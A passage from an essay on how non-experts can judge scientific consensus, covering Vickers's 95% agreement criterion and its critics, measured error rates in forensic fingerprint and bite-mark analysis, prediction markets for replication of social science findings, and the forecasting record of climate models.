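Dellsén's *Consensus versus Unanimity* develops this idea into a general argument. Dellsén starts from psychological experiments in which people conformed most when everyone else in the group agreed, and much less when even one person dissented. In his example, a layperson knows that at least 51 of 100 experts accept a theory. She thinks there is a 1% chance of groupthink, meaning that nearly all the others simply adopted the majority's view. If the other 49 thought for themselves, each had a 90% chance of accepting the theory if it is true and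 10% if it is false.

About 44 of those 49 should then accept a true theory, for a total of 95. Dellsén finds that 95 acceptances out of 100 support the theory most strongly, while complete agreement supports it only about as much as 86 acceptances would. His general result assumes that experts who think for themselves will almost never reach either level of agreement on a false theory. Consensus with some dissent is then stronger evidence than unanimity whenever

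P(consensus | true, no groupthink) / P(unanimity | true, no groupthink) > P(consensus | groupthink) / P(unanimity | groupthink).

Dissent strengthens the case for trusting the majority view when it is more typical of experts who think for themselves than of experts who defer to the majority. Dellsén restricts the argument to theories that experts might plausibly get wrong, so unanimity about the Earth being round is no cause for suspicion. The argument also works only if the dissenters have reached their own view of the evidence. If a company with a stake in the question pays someone to disagree, that disagreement is not evidence of whether the other experts think for themselves.

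### Continental drift and other test cases

A single false claim that met both of Vickers's conditions would refute his statement about history. One candidate is the claim that continents do not drift. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that they do, and most geologists rejected the idea until the 1960s.

Scientists worldwide were never close to unanimous in rejecting continental drift. Vickers, Adamo and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, write that between the 1930s and the 1950s scientists in the United States, Britain and Australia tended to dismiss drift, while those in South Africa were more open to it. Alexander du Toit in South Africa and Arthur Holmes in Britain argued for it. Some of the opposition was also less firm than it sounded, since the American geologist Arthur Mirsky later admitted to exaggerating his own to provoke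 drift's supporters.

The claim that continents don't move therefore probably failed the 95% condition, although nobody surveyed geologists at the time. But an American in 1940 who asked only American geologists could easily have concluded that the question was settled. Avoiding that mistake required asking geologists abroad.

Geologists later reached a consensus that continents do move, and satellites have since measured the movement. Vickers says that whenever scientists have reached a solid consensus and then developed instruments that could check it directly, the instruments have confirmed it. His other examples include the behaviour of viruses, the hexagonal ring of the benzene molecule and the double helix of DNA. These cases are the best evidence for his criterion because the instruments' readings don't depend on what most scientists think. Donis could accept them too, since each consensus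 implied what the instruments would show.

Other proposed counterexamples are easy to dismiss because they don't involve the large international scientific community that Vickers requires. Dellsén describes how several French physicists in the early twentieth century reported seeing N-rays, a kind of radiation that doesn't exist, after the eminent René Blondlot announced that he had discovered them. That agreement was largely confined to France. When astronomers believed that the Sun went round the Earth, no such international community existed.

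Nineteenth-century physics is a much harder counterexample to dismiss. In 1903 the physicist Albert Michelson wrote that the chance of new discoveries ever replacing the fundamental laws of physics was "exceedingly remote". Relativity and quantum mechanics soon transformed the subject. At least 95% of physicists in 1890 would plausibly have called it a fact that Newton's laws of motion hold at every speed, so Vickers has to exclude this case on the grounds that the community of physicists was not diverse enough.

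### Is the criterion shaped to exclude failures?

In *Don't we all believe in scientific facts?*, Vickers replies to three philosophers who reviewed his book, David Harker, Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Nicola Mößner, all of whom were concerned about his diversity condition. He answers that nineteenth-century physicists were a small group of wealthy white men from a few Western countries. He says he can set the standard of diversity high enough to exclude them, because he claims only that whatever meets his conditions is safe.

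That reply is logically sound, but it reduces the evidence for the criterion. If the physicists of 1890 were not diverse enough, hardly any scientific community before the mid-twentieth century was. The record in which no qualifying claim has failed then covers only several decades, not the "entire history of science", and many of those claims have had little time to fail.

Vickers's book lists thirty facts as examples. If one in ten claims that meet his criterion were false, a random sample of thirty would have only a 4% chance of containing no false ones. If one in fifty were false, the chance would be about 55%. Vickers didn't choose his examples at random, so they are weaker evidence than a random sample would be. He also knew how the historical cases had turned out when he wrote the criterion, so it accommodates them. To test it by prediction, someone would have to list the claims that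 meet it now and track whether they hold up.

Mößner (2023), in *Science evaluation and future-proof science*, asks what kind of diversity is needed, and how much. Differences of gender and ethnic background may bring different perspectives into a group, but they don't guarantee them. The physics of 1890 illustrates her point, because physicists then had few measurements of anything moving at close to the speed of light, and a more diverse group would have had the same gap in its data.

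Vickers suggests that such a group might have been more cautious about declaring facts, and cites studies in which men were more overconfident than women. One of these studies looked at share trading, so it is weak evidence about how physicists would have judged Newton's laws.

Harker imagines a community of geologists that is diverse enough to meet Vickers's conditions but still agrees that continents do not drift. Vickers replies that nothing like this has ever happened. But Harker is asking whether the criterion is reliable or has only succeeded by luck so far, and a short history without failures can't settle that.

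De Melo-Martín objects that it is circular to recognize a sufficiently diverse community by the lasting facts it produces and then use its diversity to identify lasting facts. Vickers replies that we know some facts independently and can use them to learn how much diversity is enough. For example, we know that the continents move because satellites show it. This avoids the circularity, but we then have to use direct observation to establish when agreement is reliable.

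*Identifying future-proof science*, the University of Cambridge's announcement of a talk by Vickers, adds that scientists must have reached their consensus through genuine scientific activity, which excludes assumptions that everyone shares but nobody has investigated. The requirement is sensible and might exclude some of what physicists believed in 1890, but an outsider would need to know the field's history to tell an investigated claim from an assumption.

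### How much the surviving claims say

Harker and de Melo-Martín also objected to some of Vickers's examples. De Melo-Martín pointed out that specialists still disagree about what cancer is and how to classify its types. Vickers replied that this disagreement doesn't affect the fact that smoking causes cancer. He recommends wording claims so that they would still be true after any realistic change in the details.

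Such wording makes a claim safer, just as widening a forecast does. "Smoking causes cancer" is still informative enough to act on. But a citizen worried about an asteroid impact in 2050 needs a date and a place, and the consensus that asteroids sometimes hit the Earth provides neither. The claims most likely to pass Vickers's test may often be less precise than the ones people need to judge.

De Melo-Martín wonders whether certainty is overrated, and Harker would prefer to speak of high confidence. Vickers agrees that high confidence is often enough for a decision. But he points out that scientists writing reports for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change must decide when to attach a confidence rating to a statement and when to present it simply as fact. They currently rely on a shared intuition for this.

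### What causes the agreement

Alai accepts that the criterion may have worked so far but asks why it should keep working. If 95% of scientists could come to agree for purely social reasons, past successes would be a poor guide to new cases. Vickers replies that science rewards people who find faults in accepted ideas, so more than 5% of scientists should share any serious doubt. But he grants that scientists also face pressure to conform, and he ultimately relies on the historical record.

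Alai's solution is to return to predictions. When Adams and Le Verrier calculated the position of an unknown planet, astronomers found Neptune within about one degree of the predicted place. A random guess would be that close only once in 180 times. Alai concludes that the calculation's essential assumptions also had a 1 in 180 chance of being false. That doesn't follow, because this chance also depends on how plausible the assumptions were beforehand. But the success favoured Newton's theory over guesswork by up to 180 to 1, and a community that agrees because of many such successes has good reason to.

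Even then, Alai thinks agreement may show only that a claim is partly true. Someone who believes that all swans are white may correctly predict that every swan in the Italian town of Urbino will be white, although Australia has black swans. Vickers doubts that a partly true claim would ever win 95% support. Alai suspects that some have, and would conclude from such support only that part of the claim will last.

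The two tests are largely compatible for scientists, who know how to assess predictions and can agree because those predictions succeed. Outsiders who can't assess the predictions can still use the scientists' agreement as a summary of the results.

### Measuring agreement

Outsiders still need to find out whether 95% of the relevant scientists agree. Vickers suggests looking for debate at the field's conferences and in its journals, since a real split among experts should be visible there. Mößner replies that laypeople will struggle to identify the right conferences, and that a journal's reputation and a scientist's citation count are poor measures of quality. Peter Higgs, who won a Nobel Prize, scores 9 on one common citation index, while Stephen Hawking scores 76.

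Vickers prefers to ask scientists directly. In June 2023 he and his colleagues emailed 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries and asked whether science had put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. Of the 6,807 who replied, 93.2% agreed. This was below Vickers's own 95% threshold, even though hardly any specialist disputes the claim.

Halfway through the survey, 95.2% of respondents agreed. Judging from the figures, only about 89% of later respondents did, so the two-thirds who never replied may have been even less convinced. Lack of expertise does not explain the shortfall, since 93.5% of the physicists agreed.

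The wording mattered much more. At CONICET, Argentina's main public research institution, only 78% agreed. The team suspected that "beyond reasonable doubt" had sounded awkward or led scientists to treat the question as philosophical. They later asked scientists there whether the evidence shows that a virus causes COVID-19, and 142 of the 143 who replied agreed.

Vickers and colleagues now advise against treating any percentage as a pass mark. They would use the COVID-19 result as a baseline, so about 93% agreement in a similar survey on another subject could indicate a solid consensus. This is sensible, but it makes the 95% in Vickers's criterion hard to apply literally. A claim could pass or fail depending on the question's wording or on whether the survey closes after two weeks or four.

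Surveys are still a much better measure of expert agreement than lists of dissenters. The Discovery Institute, an American organisation that opposes the theory of evolution, has collected more than 1,000 signatures from people it describes as scientists. Vickers and colleagues estimate that the world has at least ten million scientists under a definition that broad, so 1,000 dissenters would be compatible with 99.99% agreement. The list doesn't show that agreement is that high, because most scientists have never been asked to sign.

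The survey network has since become the Centre for Scientific Community Opinion Polling and Evaluation (C-SCOPE). More than 80 institutions have provisionally agreed to take part in its 2024–27 phase (C-SCOPE, *The Centre for Scientific Community Opinion Polling and Evaluation*). Linköping University (2025) reported that the organisers were still looking for permanent funding.

### How often agreement blocks good ideas

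Popular stories may exaggerate how often a strong consensus does harm by keeping better ideas out. In *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus* (2017), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander examines the first ten entries on a popular list of scientists who were supposedly ridiculed before they were proved right. He finds that only about a third fit that description.

Two cases fit well. Astronomers ignored Hannes Alfvén's ideas about electrically charged gas in space for about thirty years, and geologists spent decades rejecting J Harlen Bretz's evidence that an enormous flood had shaped eastern Washington State. Alexander gives half a point each to Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar, whose work on black holes had influential supporters from early on, and to Ernst Chladni, who persuaded most scientists within about ten years that meteorites were real.

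The other cases hardly fit. Svante Arrhenius's examiners were unimpressed by his thesis on charged atoms in solution, but leading chemists soon competed to work with him. Robert Bakker learned from his professor at Yale that dinosaurs might have been warm-blooded. Alexander estimates that recognition took perhaps ten years on average and very rarely as long as thirty.

Alexander also found that he had sometimes been wrong about what the consensus was. He had thought he was defying it by doubting the implicit association test, which is supposed to measure unconscious bias. A 2016 article on the news site Vox had led him to believe that no sensible person questioned the test, but critical reviews of the research had been appearing since 2009. People who learn about a consensus from the news may therefore be disputing a journalist's account of it.

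Ten cases from one list are weak evidence about how quickly science accepts good ideas. Continental drift took about fifty years to be accepted, longer than any of them. The list also includes only people whose ideas were eventually accepted, so it leaves out good ideas that never recovered from rejection and the far more numerous bad ideas that experts were right to reject. Someone deciding whether to believe a maverick today needs to know how often rejected ideas turn out to be right, and a list of successes can't provide that figure.

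## Three fields where agreement and accuracy have both been measured

We can only test whether expert agreement is a good guide in fields where people have recorded what experts believed and measured how often they were right. Forensic science, experimental social science and climate science are three such fields, and their results are very different.

### Forensic science: from general acceptance to error rates

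At James Frye's murder trial in Washington, D.C., the judge refused to let a defense expert testify that changes in Frye's blood pressure showed he was telling the truth. An appeals court upheld the refusal in 1923 because the blood pressure test had not yet gained "general acceptance" in its field. For most of the next seventy years, many American courts used this rule, known as *Frye*, to decide which scientific evidence a jury could hear. The rule relies on expert agreement and was designed for judges who cannot check the science themselves.

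In 1993, the Supreme Court replaced the *Frye* rule of general acceptance for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a case about whether a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects. It told judges to consider whether anyone had tested the method, whether other scientists had reviewed it, its known or potential error rate and the standards governing its use. General acceptance became one factor among several. According to Physics Today's *Courtroom forensic evidence often lacks scientific validity, report finds*, forensic evidence now had to rest on empirical data, not just on its practitioners' established procedures. Most states have followed *Daubert*, though some, including New York, still use *Frye*.

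General acceptance is an especially weak test of forensic methods because people in the field often make their living from them. Forensic dentists, for example, are likely to tell a judge that they accept bite-mark analysis, since dentists who doubt it have little reason to take it up.

After *Daubert*, judges still admitted many methods whose accuracy nobody had measured. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists and engineers who advised the White House, reviewed several of them in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*. In each method, an examiner judges whether a mark from a crime scene and a sample from a suspect have the same source. The council held that an examiner's experience, training and professional standing cannot replace measured accuracy. Examiners seldom find out whether they were right in real cases, so they can practise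 for thirty years without learning how often they make mistakes.

The remedy is a "black box" study, in which researchers give examiners pairs of marks whose true sources are known and count the wrong answers, without asking how the examiners reached them. According to NAAG's *Presidential Council Issues Report Arguing That Ballistics Testimony Should Not Be Admitted*, the council looked at seven methods and found only two valid: analysis of DNA from one person or a simple mixture, and fingerprint comparison.

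### How often fingerprint examiners are wrong

For decades, fingerprint examiners told juries that their method had an error rate of zero if they applied it properly. PCAST relied on two studies that measured the rate of false matches, in which an examiner says that prints from different people came from the same person. The FBI and a contractor, Noblis, ran one, which tested 169 examiners on about 100 pairs of prints each. The Miami-Dade County police department in Florida ran the other.

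| Study | False matches among conclusive answers | Measured rate | PCAST's upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI and Noblis | 6 of 3,628 | 1 in 605 | 1 in 306 |
| Miami-Dade | 42 of 995 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 18 |

The upper limit allows for the possibility that examiners who made only six false matches were lucky and would usually make more. Up to 35 of the Miami-Dade errors may have been clerical, such as writing down the wrong finger. Without them the measured error rate would be about 1 in 137, but a clerical error can also send an innocent person to prison.

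These rates limit how much a reported match can prove. If examiners declare a false match once in 605 comparisons, a match multiplies the odds that the suspect left the print by at most 605. Suppose any of a thousand people could have left it, and there is no other evidence against the suspect. The probability that the print is the suspect's is then only about 38%. At the Miami-Dade rate it would be about 2%. The error rates are averages, and a match on a clear print should be more reliable than one on a smudged print.

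In the FBI study, a second examiner working independently would have caught every false match. But in practice the second examiner has often known what the first concluded. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, three FBI examiners and a court-appointed expert all matched a fingerprint from the scene to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Spanish police then found that it belonged to an Algerian man. The later experts knew of the earlier match, so the agreement of all four was much weaker evidence than four independent opinions would have been.

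To and Cuellar (2026), in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, describe a later FBI study in which researchers gave 156 examiners 100 pairs of prints each. The researchers found the comparison prints by searching the FBI's huge database, which tends to turn up the most similar-looking prints from strangers. The rate of false matches was 0.29%, or about 1 in 345. This was higher than in the earlier FBI study but just within the upper limit that PCAST had set nine years before.

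Even these figures depend on how researchers count the comparisons that examiners call inconclusive. Suppose an examiner compares 100 pairs of prints from different people, declares 2 false matches, correctly rules out 48 and calls the other 50 inconclusive. The error rate is 2% of all answers but 4% of the conclusive ones. PCAST used conclusive answers because those are the ones likely to lead to a conviction. Examiners who know they are taking a test may also call more of the difficult pairs inconclusive than they would at work.

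### Bite marks and the profession's reply

Bite-mark analysis did far worse. PCAST concluded that forensic dentists could not identify the source of a bite mark with reasonable accuracy, and could not even agree reliably on whether an injury was a human bite. The dentists Adam Freeman and Iain Pretty showed 39 certified examiners photographs of 100 injuries and first asked whether there was enough evidence to say if each injury was a human bite. The examiners were unanimous on only four.

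Forensic dentists broadly agreed that their method worked, but they reached different conclusions when they used it. An outsider who asked only about the method would have been misled. A simple test of whether examiners gave the same answer would have exposed the problem, even if nobody knew who had made the bite marks. The Intercept (2021) reported that bite-mark evidence had contributed to more than 30 wrongful convictions, while some forensic dentists still called their work invaluable and reliable.

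Police and prosecutors rejected the council's report. According to The Intercept's *FBI and DOJ Vow to Continue Using Junk Science* (2016), the FBI called it "erroneous" and "overbroad", and the Justice Department indicated that it would ignore the recommendations. The National District Attorneys Association, which represents 2,500 district attorneys, wrote to President Obama to object to the report's logic (NDAA, 2016). PCAST replied to its critics in a January 2017 addendum and maintained that only testing can establish how accurate a method is.

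Some of the objections were reasonable. The blog For-Sci-Law (2016) pointed out that a margin of error extends in both directions, so the same data fit a lower rate of false matches equally well. For the FBI study, the lower end of a 95% range for that rate is about 1 in 1,650. Other forensic scientists argued that doctors also rely on experience, and that examiners should say openly what their conclusions rest on instead of having courts ban them. That would be a good rule for a method known to be fairly accurate. It does little for bite marks, because a dentist who admits to relying on experience still can't tell the jury how often judgments based on it have been wrong.

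A few months after PCAST's report, the Justice Department disbanded the national commission that was meant to improve forensic science, according to ASIS International's *Flawed Forensics* (2017). But in 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, reviewed bite-mark analysis and also found that it lacked a sufficient scientific basis. Courts are still deciding how the report affects the forensic evidence they admit. A federal database, *Post-PCAST Court Decisions Assessing the Admissibility of Forensic Science Evidence*, collects the rulings, and its entry was updated as recently as November 2025.

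Bite-mark analysis is a clear case of agreement without accuracy. Vickers could fairly reply that a few hundred dentists with a shared livelihood are not a large and diverse scientific community, and that scientists outside the trade were sceptical once they looked. But judges applying *Frye* had no definition that required such a community, and they mistook the dentists' agreement for scientific consensus. Fingerprint examiners were just as united, and their method turned out to be fairly accurate, so nobody could have distinguished the accurate method from the inaccurate one by how many experts believed in each.

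### Can scientists tell which findings will hold up?

Since about 2012, researchers in several large social science projects have repeated published experiments with new participants and tested expert judgment by asking other scientists to forecast the results beforehand. A replication usually counts as successful if it finds a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original.

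In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015) asked psychologists to predict whether 44 studies from three leading psychology journals would replicate. The psychologists first stated in a survey how likely they thought each study was to replicate. They then received $100 each to trade contracts that paid $1 if a study replicated and nothing if it didn't. A price of 70 cents means that the traders as a group put the chance of replication at roughly 70%. Nobody could trade on a replication they were helping to carry out.

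Of the 41 replications finished in time, 16 succeeded. If a figure above 50% counts as a prediction of success, the final market prices were right for 71% of the studies and the average survey answers for 58%. When Dreber and colleagues gave more weight to people who rated themselves as more expert, the survey was right half the time. Someone who predicted that every study would fail would have been right 61% of the time, more often than either version of the survey, although nobody knew beforehand that failures would be so common.

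In *Predicting replicability* (2021), Gordon, Viganola and colleagues combined this project with three later ones. In one of these, Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. The new experiments had about five times as many participants as the originals on average, so they could detect effects as small as half the original size, according to the Center for Open Science's *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018).

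| Project | Findings | Replicated | Average market forecast | Market right | Survey right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology (Dreber) | 40 | 38% | 56% | 70% | 58% |
| Economics | 18 | 61% | 75% | 61% | 61% |
| Psychology (Many Labs 2) | 24 | 46% | 64% | 75% | 67% |
| *Nature* and *Science* (Camerer) | 21 | 62% | 63% | 86% | 86% |
| All four | 103 | 49% | 63% | 73% | 66% |

Scientists can partly predict which findings will replicate, and they were especially good at identifying those that wouldn't. Of the 31 findings that traders expected to fail, only three replicated, while about a third of those they expected to succeed failed. But the scientists were too optimistic in almost every project, and in economics they did no better than someone who predicted that every finding would replicate.

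### Are markets better than surveys?

The case for markets over surveys is weaker than it appears in the table. The gap between 73% and 66% could easily be due to chance. Gordon and colleagues found a clearer advantage when they measured the average distance between each forecast and the outcome, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. The market's average error was 0.384 and the survey's was 0.423. But this unsquared penalty rewards exaggerated forecasts, and market prices were more extreme than survey averages. When Gordon and colleagues made the survey forecasts more extreme by using the share of people who thought each finding would replicate, the survey's error fell to 0.39, almost the same as the market's.

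A simple rule, predicting that a finding will replicate only if its original *p*-value was 0.005 or less, does about as well as either. (The *p*-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect.) Findings that met this cutoff replicated 74% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. These figures imply that the rule would have been right about 73% of the time, the same as the markets.

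Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, turned this idea into probability forecasts. They used each field's published results to estimate how large its true effects tend to be, then calculated each finding's chance of replicating from its *p*-value. They compared these forecasts with market prices for 70 findings using the Brier score, in which lower is better and a constant forecast of 50% gets 0.25.

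| Field | Traders' prices | *p*-value model |
|---|---|---|
| Social science | 0.190 | 0.217 |
| Economics | 0.226 | 0.188 |
| Psychology | 0.243 | 0.243 |
| Average of the three fields | 0.220 | 0.216 |

The overall difference is tiny. The traders had to commit to their predictions in advance, whereas Vu and Faridani already knew how the replications had turned out when they wrote the paper, although they didn't use those results to estimate the model. Even so, the comparison casts some doubt on the view that experts add a great deal. The model used one number from each paper and did about as well as traders who could read the papers, judge whether the ideas were plausible and draw on years of experience.

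The newest large project is SCORE, funded by the US Defense Department's research agency. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner and colleagues, 2026) reports the project's attempts to replicate claims from 164 papers in fields ranging from economics to education. About 49% of the papers replicated, and the typical effect was less than half the size of the original. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of forecasting such results. One used markets and paid surveys, and the other had people discuss each claim in small groups before giving their own estimates. The researchers collected forecasts for 3,000 papers and checked them against 37 replications.

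Markets were right about 73% of the time and groups about 68%. For a randomly chosen pair of findings, one that replicated and one that failed, both methods had a 76% chance of ranking the successful one higher. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives higher success rates, 76% and 78%, but these come from whichever way of combining the forecasts performed best, and choosing that after seeing the results makes any forecaster look more accurate. With only 37 replications, we can't reliably tell which method is more accurate.

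SCORE also tried three automated methods, and none was consistently effective. Later systems have improved. In a public competition that the Center for Open Science ran, no team beat a constant forecast of 50% in the first round, but every team's best model beat it in the second.

Scientists also remain optimistic about replication. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) asked forecasters whether classic experiments in social psychology and decision-making would replicate. Traders expected 70% of them to replicate, and 57% did. Market prices were only moderately related to the outcomes, and Chandrashekar and colleagues conclude that we learn much more from running a replication than from forecasting one.

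### Hanson's proposal: keep the experts' judgment and score it

The idea behind these markets is older than the experiments. In *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990), the economist Robin Hanson complained that academic institutions reward scientists for being popular rather than right. He wanted to keep consensus but have scientists form it by betting, so that the market price of a claim would show what they collectively believed and those who turned out to be right would profit. Funders could then pay for progress on a question without having to choose which people or methods to support.

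This combines the two tests. An outsider still relies on the experts' collective judgment, but that judgment has a predictive record, and each expert has a reason to be accurate.

Hanson later designed a way of setting prices that makes the connection with scoring rules exact, and the replication markets used it. A computer offers to trade with anyone. A trader who moves the price of a claim from *p* to *q* receives

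b × (ln *q* − ln *p*) if the claim comes true, and

b × [ln(1 − *q*) − ln(1 − *p*)] if it doesn't,

where b sets the size of the stakes. This is the difference between the log scores of the new price and the old one. Suppose that b is $100 and a psychologist moves the price of a finding from 50% to 20%. She gains $47 if the replication fails and loses $92 if it succeeds. Because the log score is strictly proper, her expected profit is highest if she moves the price to the probability she really believes.

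In Hanson's market, only people who improve on the existing forecast can expect to profit, whereas an ordinary poll counts people who copy their colleagues as much as those who think for themselves. The market therefore partly solves the problem of experts following one another. But traders can still all share the same mistaken assumption, as their optimism about replication suggests.

Simply Statistics' *Prediction Markets for Science* (2015) raises the more basic objection that most traders will not have run an experiment on the claim, so they contribute opinions and no new data. It adds that scientists ultimately settle a hypothesis by agreeing about it after repeated experiments. The first point is correct, but it applies to every use of expert judgment. Opinions about existing evidence can still be useful to someone who can't assess that evidence, particularly when there is a record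 of how often such opinions have been right.

Opinions can also help scientists decide which experiments to run. In one trial, 162 social scientists traded on whether 41 online experiments would replicate. They knew that the organizers would repeat the 12 with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest and two chosen at random. Ten of the top 12 replicated, compared with four of the bottom 12.

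The blog's second point is more troublesome, because somebody has to decide which bets win. The organizers of the replication markets fixed the rule beforehand, but other rules would have given different results. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions of a successful replication to SCORE's results, and the success rate ranged from 29% to 75%. A failed replication may also be only weak evidence against the original claim. Vu and Faridani estimate that when a finding in experimental economics has a *p*-value of 0.05, there is a 16% chance that the true effect is close to zero. A failed replication of the same size raises that chance to only 21%, while a successful one lowers it to 2%.

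Many claims also take too long or cost too much to settle. A geologist who believed in continental drift in 1930 could have bought contracts on it cheaply but might have died before the question was settled. Dreber and colleagues take a partial solution from Hanson's paper, which is to hold markets on many claims and then test a random sample. Since any claim might be chosen, traders have reason to be careful about all of them. This works for psychology experiments, which are fairly cheap to repeat. It would be harder for large field trials, and it can't help with a claim that nobody knows how to test.

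Scoring has so far improved expert judgment only modestly. Its clearest benefit is that outsiders can use the scores to correct the experts' forecasts. In the first psychology market, a finding priced at 60% had roughly a 43% chance of replicating, according to the line that Dreber and colleagues fitted to the results. Outsiders could not learn from an unscored consensus that they should make such an adjustment. However, the scientists who forecast the *Nature* and *Science* results were not overoptimistic, so a correction that suits one set of findings could make the forecasts for another less accurate.

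### Climate science: the consensus and the record

Nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet. John Cook and colleagues (2013) read the abstracts of 11,944 climate papers and found that about a third took a position on the cause of recent warming, and 97% of those attributed it to humans. A survey of Earth scientists by Krista Myers and colleagues (2021) found 91% agreement overall and almost 99% among the 153 respondents whose climate expertise the team had independently confirmed. Among those who had published at least 20 climate papers in 2015–2019, agreement was 100%. The consensus passes Vickers's 95% threshold if the relevant scientists are climate specialists, but not if they include all Earth scientists.

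Climate scientists have also been making forecasts for long enough to check them. *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared projections of global surface temperature from models published between 1970 and 2007 with the temperatures that followed. Of 17 projections, 10 were consistent with the observed warming.

A projection can go wrong in two ways. The model may misjudge how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, or the modeller may misjudge how much gas people will emit. Climate scientists measure the combined effect of greenhouse gases and other influences as *forcing*, the change in the Earth's energy balance in watts per square metre. To a good approximation,

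warming = response per unit of forcing × increase in forcing.

Suppose a model projects 0.9°C of warming because its author expected forcing to increase by 1.8 watts per square metre. If forcing increases by 1.2 watts and the world warms by 0.6°C, the projection was 50% too high. But warming per watt was 0.5°C in both the model and the real climate, so the error was in the assumed emissions, not the physics. When Hausfather and colleagues corrected for this, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

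The best-known example is the projection James Hansen of NASA published in 1988. The scenario he considered most plausible overstated later warming by about 50%. Much of the error came from overestimating future levels of methane and of the industrial gases that countries soon restricted to protect the ozone layer.

Someone deciding whether to cut emissions needs to know how the climate will respond to them, so 14 out of 17 is the relevant score. A city planning its drainage needs to know what will happen, so a model's errors about emissions count against it. Hausfather and colleagues also made the correction after the outcome was known, which gave them more room for judgment than a direct comparison would have, although their data and code are public.

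### How strong is the climate record?

RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, concluded that the models were right "for mostly the right reasons". One of the paper's four authors, Gavin Schmidt, helps run the blog, so scientists were grading their own field. This makes outside criticism more valuable, but it isn't a reason to reject the result.

Ross McKitrick, an economist, called the study interesting and valuable but argued that its main statistical comparison was set up incorrectly (McKitrick 2020). He thought a better version would agree with other research in which models warmed faster than the real climate. His criticism applies to the corrected score, not to the direct comparison, in which 10 of 17 projections succeeded.

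The 17 projections are also not independent tests, because most were checked against overlapping parts of the same temperature record. Astronomers can test their methods on thousands of asteroids, but climate modellers have only one Earth. If some natural process had happened to warm the planet over those decades, it would have made all of these models look better at once. The projections are more impressive when compared with what rivals expected. The world had warmed little between 1940 and 1970, so someone who extended that trend would have missed the warming that followed. In 2005 the climate modeller James Annan bet two Russian solar physicists $10,000 that 2012–2017 would be warmer than 1998–2003. The physicists expected a weaker Sun to cool the planet. The later period was warmer. This is the kind of test Hanson had in mind, although it could show only the direction of the change and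 not its size.

Sea level provides a partly separate test. In 2025 Torbjörn Törnqvist of Tulane University and his colleagues compared satellite measurements with projections that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had published in the mid-1990s. The panel's most likely projection was a rise of 8 cm by now, and satellites have measured 9 cm, according to heise online's *Climate change*. Törnqvist said the researchers were amazed at how good such crude early projections had been, according to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*.

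However, the projected total was nearly right for thirty years because its errors partly cancelled. The projections underestimated the contribution from melting ice sheets by about 2 cm, and other errors must have offset roughly half of that. Ice sheets hold enough water to raise the sea by many metres, so the forecast could go badly wrong later if the ice melts faster.

### The Department of Energy's report

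In July 2025, the US Department of Energy published a report by five well-known critics of mainstream climate science, including McKitrick and the atmospheric scientist John Christy. The five accept that greenhouse gases warm the planet but argue that models exaggerate the effect.

Their strongest evidence comes from the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere. In 2020 McKitrick and Christy compared 38 of the latest models with satellite and balloon measurements for 1979–2014. Every model warmed faster than the observations in both the lower and middle troposphere. If the models' errors were random, some should have been too cool. The Energy Department report also points out that the models' estimates of how much the world would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled range widely, from 1.8°C to 5.7°C.

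More than 85 climate scientists, organized by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, responded with a review of over 400 pages, in which they said the report misrepresented research and cited it selectively. Hausfather complained that the report used a chart from the supplement to his 2020 paper to show that early models assumed too much carbon dioxide, but left out the paper's main finding, that the models had projected warming well.

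Critics and mainstream climate scientists disagree less about the troposphere than their dispute suggests. The IPCC itself said in 2021 that most models overstated warming high in the tropical atmosphere, partly because they simulated too much warming in the tropical oceans during those years. Natural variation in the oceans may explain some of that excess, so the mismatch alone doesn't show that the models respond too strongly to carbon dioxide. But it is still a failure, and a fair record of the models' predictions should include it alongside their successes in predicting surface warming.

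The IPCC has also stopped treating the spread of model results as its forecast. It now combines the models with evidence from past climates and recent warming, and in 2021 it put the likely warming from doubled carbon dioxide at 2.5°C to 4°C. That range is much narrower than the models' spread, and it rests partly on experts' judgment about how far to trust each kind of evidence. It will be decades before anyone can check that judgment against actual warming.

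The consensus that humans are warming the planet has a good forecasting record. The critics' best evidence concerns how much warming to expect and where, which agreement on the cause doesn't settle. Rainfall in one region or sea level on one coast is harder to project accurately than a global average, so an outsider has less reliable evidence about those. Camargo, Malagón-Santos and colleagues, in *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations*, note that the newest models' projections begin around 2020. That leaves too few years of measurements to test them, so researchers have to judge them by how well older models did.

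## Whether predicting a result counts for more than fitting it afterwards

Climate modellers can test a model against later temperatures, or adjust it until it reproduces temperatures they already know. People who judge science by its forecasts assume predicting later temperatures is the harder test. Philosophers have disagreed about this since the nineteenth century. The answer matters to outsiders, who usually see a finished theory but not how scientists developed it.

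In *The Paradox of Predictivism*, Barnes illustrates the problem with a choice between two financial advisers. Both have explained in detail why investments rose and fell over the past five years, but one gave his explanation before the period began and the other gave hers afterwards. Many people would prefer the adviser who made the forecasts. Yet if the two explanations were identical, it is hard to see why the date should matter.

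### Whewell, Mill and Keynes

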